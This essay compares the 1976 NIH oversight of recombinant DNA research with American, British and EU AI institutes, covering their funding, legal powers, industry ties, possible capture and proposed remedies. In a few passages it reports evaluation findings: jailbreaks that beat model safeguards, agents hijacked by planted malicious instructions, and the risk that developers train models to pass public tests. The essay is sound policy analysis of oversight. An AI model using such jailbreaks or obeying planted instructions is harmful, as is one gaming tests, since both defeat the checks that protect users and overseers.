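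Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. He said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The United States narrowed its own institute's focus in a similar way a few months later, but Kyle did not give the British institute any duty to speak for industry. However, the same announcement included an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, to explore the use of AI in public services.

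If the Associated Press's comparison is right, the institute has about $80 million a year. Like NIH, it spends some of its money on grants, but its grants fund research into making AI safe. In 2025 it started a £15 million fund for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Anthropic was one of the fund's outside backers.

The British institute is well funded but has no more legal power than the American one. Leading developers have promised it access to models before release, and several have signed memoranda with the government, but no law obliges them to keep those promises. The institute could not order a developer to supply a model, or to supply it early enough for proper testing.

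### Europe gave one office both jobs and real powers

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the AI Office in January 2024 inside its department for digital policy. In the founding decision, the Commission told the Office to help carry out the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and to support faster development and use of trustworthy AI for the sake of Europe's competitiveness and growth. The Office divides this work among units, including one for safety, one for regulation and compliance, and one for innovation, but they share the same leadership.

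Its strongest powers concern general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. Since August 2025, developers of new models have had to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. The Act classifies the most capable models as having "systemic risk" and presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of those models must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

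The Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these rules in their first year. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Acting through the Office, it can now demand documents and evaluate a model itself. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

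In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the Office also supervise AI products whose maker developed the underlying model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The original Act gave much of that supervision to national authorities.

The Act provides one outside check on the Office, a scientific panel that can warn it about a dangerous model. The panel's members must be independent of AI developers, a rule that NIH's RAC did not have. But the panel only advises, and the Commission, which decides whether to act, also wants Europe to catch up in AI.

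### The three bodies beside the NIH of 1976

| | NIH, 1976 | CAISSI | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Congress paid NIH, and NIH paid for most of the research it oversaw | The US government, $10 million a year; developers fund their own research | The British government, about $80 million a year; developers fund their own research | The EU budget; developers mostly fund their own research |
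| What it promotes | Biomedical research, including rDNA | American industry, adoption of AI, US dominance of standards | Safety research; its ministry promotes the AI industry | Development and use of trustworthy AI in Europe |
| What it scrutinises | Laboratory hazards of rDNA experiments | National security risks of models; flaws in adversaries' systems | Serious risks of advanced AI, especially to security | General-purpose models' compliance with the AI Act, including systemic risks |
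| What it can compel | Grantees' compliance, by threatening their grants; nothing from companies without grants | Nothing; access is voluntary | Nothing; access is voluntary | Documents, access to models, corrective measures and fines, through the Commission |
| To whom it answers | The Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare | The Commerce Secretary through NIST, and informally the White House | The technology secretary | The European Commission, whose decisions the EU's courts can review |

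## Does the critique of NIH apply to AI institutes?

NIH could discipline university biologists because they needed its money. CAISI and the British institute, by contrast, depend on developers for access to unreleased models, and neither can block a release. They issue no permits, so if their ties to a government that promotes AI distort their work, the damage will show in what they test and publish. The EU AI Office can compel developers to comply, which makes it legally closer to NIH and in some ways stronger than NIH was.

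Earlier comparisons of rDNA with AI mostly focus on issues other than NIH's dual role. Michael Vermeer's RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024) covers genetic engineering alongside nuclear technology, the internet and encryption, and is mainly about how far people agreed on the risks and on norms for handling them. Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* (2024) is more about the limits of letting experts govern themselves.

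### Punishing a company you depend on

NIH lost research it wanted when it punished a grantee. CAISI would instead risk losing access to models, because a company that dislikes a finding can supply its next model late or not at all. The British institute runs the same risk, and its ministry also wants these companies to invest in Britain.

CAISSI's parent department, Commerce, can also impose export controls, which are a harsher tool. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed them on Anthropic, and the company's Fable and Mythos models were taken down. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes the controls as effectively a licensing regime. Lutnick was therefore willing to hurt an American AI company even though his department speaks for the industry. This also weakens the idea that CAISSI's findings can have no legal consequences, since CAISSI reports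 to an official who can act on them.

The AI Office does not depend on goodwill for access. But it is supposed to speed up the spread of AI in Europe, and a severe penalty could slow it. Most leading developers are American, though, so punishing one would hurt European industry less than a lost grant hurt NIH. Any leniency is more likely to benefit a European company. The Office has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026, too short a time to test this.

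### Where the testers come from

Many of the people who know how to test advanced models learned at the companies that build them. The British institute recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI for senior posts. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, reached the agreements that let it test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. She left in February 2025 and later went to work for Anthropic. Jake Taylor, who set up the renamed centre at NIST, now runs an AI company.

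The critics' complaint about NIH's committee therefore applies to AI institutes, and so does NIH's answer that the work needs experts. The AI Office's scientific panel is a partial safeguard, because its members must be independent of developers.

In one American case, by contrast, industry ties may have counted against a candidate. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to run the institute, and then dropped him. According to MeriTalk, the *Washington Post* reported that the White House had him removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. A department official gave a vaguer explanation, telling Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that the department had decided to go in another direction. If the *Post* was right, the White House was probably not applying a general rule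 against industry ties, because such a rule would have stopped the department from choosing Burns. Chris Fall took over, and Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) reported his departure three months later.

### Who narrowed the question

NIH turned a broad public question into one about laboratory accidents. The American and British AI institutes have also narrowed their focus, dropping their work on bias to concentrate on security, but ministers made that decision for them.

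CAISI's decision to stop publishing censorship results is harder to explain as a favour to American companies. In its early reports on Chinese models, CAISI measured how often the models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's claims. By August 2026 it had stopped publishing such results, and Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to Lutnick to ask why. The results made Chinese products look bad, so an institute that cared only about American sales would have kept publishing them.

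The AI Office has the broadest question of the three, because the AI Act also covers copyright and documentation. Companies tried to narrow that question while legislators were writing the law. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, reports that one European researcher said industry had pushed for a wide exemption for open-source models and for higher computing thresholds, so that fewer models would count as advanced.

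### Keeping other overseers out

Fredrickson worked to keep rDNA under NIH's control. CAISI's mandate gives it a similar job abroad, resisting foreign regulation of American technology. At home, it more often loses control to other parts of government. The White House has drawn CAISI's senior officials closer, and the executive order of June 2026 gave a central part of the new cyber testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service.

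That order creates a different dual role. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, Mingyan Liu points out that the NSA's director both sets the classified standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. That decision determines which models the government asks to see before their release, and nobody outside the agencies can catch a mistake. This conflict between setting a standard and deciding which models meet it could arise even if the NSA had no interest in promoting AI.

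The European Commission wants to move some supervision from national authorities to the AI Office. This resembles NIH's attempt to keep oversight of recombinant DNA research for itself, except that the Office has the legal powers NIH lacked. The British institute has no duty to resist other regulators.

### Where their reach ends

NIH had authority only where it gave grants. The American and British institutes can test a model only as far as its developer allows. The large exception is "open-weight" models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Several Chinese companies release such models, and CAISI can test them without the companies' permission.

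CAISI had less freedom with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, which it tested with the British institute in July 2026, around the planned release of the model's weights. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* says that the way the model was hosted limited the two institutes to a selection of cyber tests. The AI Office can demand access, but a developer could avoid such a demand by not offering the model in Europe.

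### Can a body without powers have a conflict?

CAISI's defenders can reasonably reply that it licenses nothing, so it has no regulatory decisions to skew in industry's favour. The Atomic Energy Commission, by contrast, licensed reactors, and NIH could cut off a laboratory's funds. It is also ordinary for a government body to measure products and help companies sell them, as NIST has long done.

But other people act on the measurements. CAISSI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, to support the evaluation of AI systems during purchasing. Companies also use its findings. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, cites CAISSI's assessment of a Chinese competitor's model when criticising that model's weak safeguards. Anthropic also gives CAISSI its own models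 to test.

Lutnick used the findings more bluntly. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, he says that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". An agency without licensing power can still mislead buyers by publishing only what helps one side.

### What CAISSI has published

The institute's record gives some way of checking whether it does this.

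| Published | Model | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024, with the British institute | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, US) | Abilities in biology, cyberattack and software; known tricks usually beat the built-in safeguards |
| December 2024, with the British institute | o1 (OpenAI, US) | Abilities in the same three fields |
| September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models (China) | Behind American models in performance, cost and security |
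| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot, China) | Best Chinese model yet, but behind the leading American ones; highly censored in Chinese |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | About eight months behind; good value |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, China) | Probably the best open-weight model at its release; mixed safeguards |
| July 2026, with the British institute | Kimi K3 (Moonshot, China) | Well below the best models at cyberattack; safeguards did not stop it attempting attacks |
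| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai, China) | The strongest open-weight model for cyberattack |

There are two known reports on American models, both from the Biden years, and six on Chinese models since Lutnick refounded the institute. NIST's list of the institute's publications appears to omit the Kimi K2 report, so it may omit others. By May 2026 the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations but published only a handful.

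The reports on Chinese models are often detailed. For the first DeepSeek report, staff compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when staff used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times more likely than agents built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from a user's task.

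The later reports are more restrained in tone and less convenient for Lutnick. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* found the Chinese model cheaper to use than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported that the model seemed to resist jailbreaks and hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. An institute that only advertised American companies would not have published either result.

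The V4 report also shows how much a model's measured performance depends on the choice of tests. Staff compared models using a method from school testing. They gave each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and assumed that the chance of success depends on the difference between them. They fitted these scores to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to five fields such as mathematics and cyber. V4 matched an American model about eight months old on these tests, but matched American models about two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report.

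A biased examiner could shift a result by months in the same way, without faking any scores. CAISI guarded against this by committing to its benchmarks before it saw the results.

These reports use American models as a baseline for comparison. The Kimi K3 assessment presents their scores as evidence of an American lead, but the same scores could support a warning about the American models. The most capable models in the comparison took full control of the targeted software in 20 of 41 test cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, the best American models completed 28.5 of 32 steps on average, against 17 for Kimi K3. The institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards for these tests, whereas the public versions keep them on. Even so, a reader who wanted to know which models could do the most damage would look first at the American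 ones, and CAISI has published no separate assessment of any of them since 2024.

This gap does not prove that CAISI hides American companies' failures. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. Its staff can also download many of those models freely, while American developers give it access to theirs under agreements, sometimes for classified work.

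The administration may also have ordered the institute to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that it did. The institute still published some work after that. The GLM-5.3 assessment came out in September, and in November, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the institute asked for comments on a draft about how to test models. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News earlier that November, which said the institute had stopped publishing its research, was therefore too sweeping. But the three evaluations in the table that came out after the reported order were all of Chinese models.

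Proving bias would require evidence that CAISI kept quiet about a serious flaw in an American model that it would have published if the model were Chinese. Outsiders cannot look for that evidence while its results for American models stay private. Whether or not CAISI is biased, the public is getting a lopsided picture, even if every published number is right.

### Captured by whom?

Regulatory capture means that an overseer comes to serve those it oversees. Wei and Ezell's team held 17 interviews about it with experts on American AI policy in January and February 2024. The team did not approach anyone who was then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. In 15 interviews, experts said companies influenced policy by setting the agenda. Advocacy came up in 13 interviews, and companies' management of information in nine. But most of the experts did not think companies had captured American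 policy yet. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about strict rules that would shut out small competitors.

The interviews are out of date because they predate both the Trump administration's changes and CAISI's reports on China. Newer evidence points to the White House more than to companies. The White House has taken closer charge of the institute's officials and kept the voluntary testing framework secret. The government released 132 pages of records after the non-profit Protect Democracy sued, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly everything of interest blacked out. In November, the administration declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

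Wei and colleagues count something as capture only if industry influence caused it and it harmed the public. By that definition, these events are evidence of political control, but capture remains unproven. Companies may have asked for the secrecy, but the public record does not show that they did. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because a rule that keeps company money and staff out of CAISSI would not prevent White House control.

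### Four remedies and what they cost

Congress could leave testing with CAISI and move its promotional tasks to another part of the Commerce Department, much as it split the Atomic Energy Commission. The institute would then no longer have to test a company's models while opposing foreign regulation of the same company. But developers may cooperate partly because CAISI is a friendly contact in government, and a purely critical body might get access to fewer models. Experts are also scarce, and $10 million a year is not much to split between two offices. Britain's rDNA rules also loosened, even though its oversight was organized differently from that of the United States.

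Liu's proposal for the NSA's tests is milder. Government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would act as outside assessors, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. The centres do not take developers' money, because their contracts restrict outside work. Liu accepts that the extra step would take time and resources. The centres would also depend on the Department of Defense, which wants powerful AI for itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* goes further, proposing an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators so that developers would no longer choose who examines them.

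A statute could make the institute independent by fixing its mission, protecting its director and letting it report directly to Congress. This fits the troubles of 2026 better than separation does, since CAISI lost two directors in about three months and its officials were drawn into the White House. The drawback is that the institute would be further from the people who control classified information and can act on a warning. A law could also lock in a bad mandate, and the House draft would write the dual role into statute.

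One remedy is to bring in outsiders. Lay members improved the RAC's standing, and trade unionists may have slowed deregulation in Britain. CAISSI has no comparable committee that votes on experiments, so outsiders would need a real task, such as approving the choice of tests and reading the unpublished results. They would need security clearances, which take time and reduce the number of candidates. Without technical help, they would also depend on the staff they were supposed to check. Wei and his colleagues recommend building expertise outside industry, which would make this remedy work better but take years.

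**Require publication.** The law could make CAISSI publish a short result for every evaluation by a deadline, in the same form for American and foreign models. This is the most direct remedy for biased information. The institute could withhold details that would help attackers and give developers time to fix a flaw. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, wants the testing tools themselves to be public and standardised so that others can check the results, but developers could then train their models to pass. DeepSeek V4's weaker scores on private tests are a reason to keep some questions secret while publishing the results.

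The harder problem is that testing is voluntary. A developer that expected a bad public result could refuse to take part, and the House draft would avoid that by letting companies veto the release of their information. The AI Office could publish more without losing access, because it can compel developers to cooperate. Congress or Parliament could solve the access problem by giving CAISSI or the British institute the same power, but that would make the institute a regulator, and it could no longer be defended on the ground that it has no regulatory decisions to corrupt.
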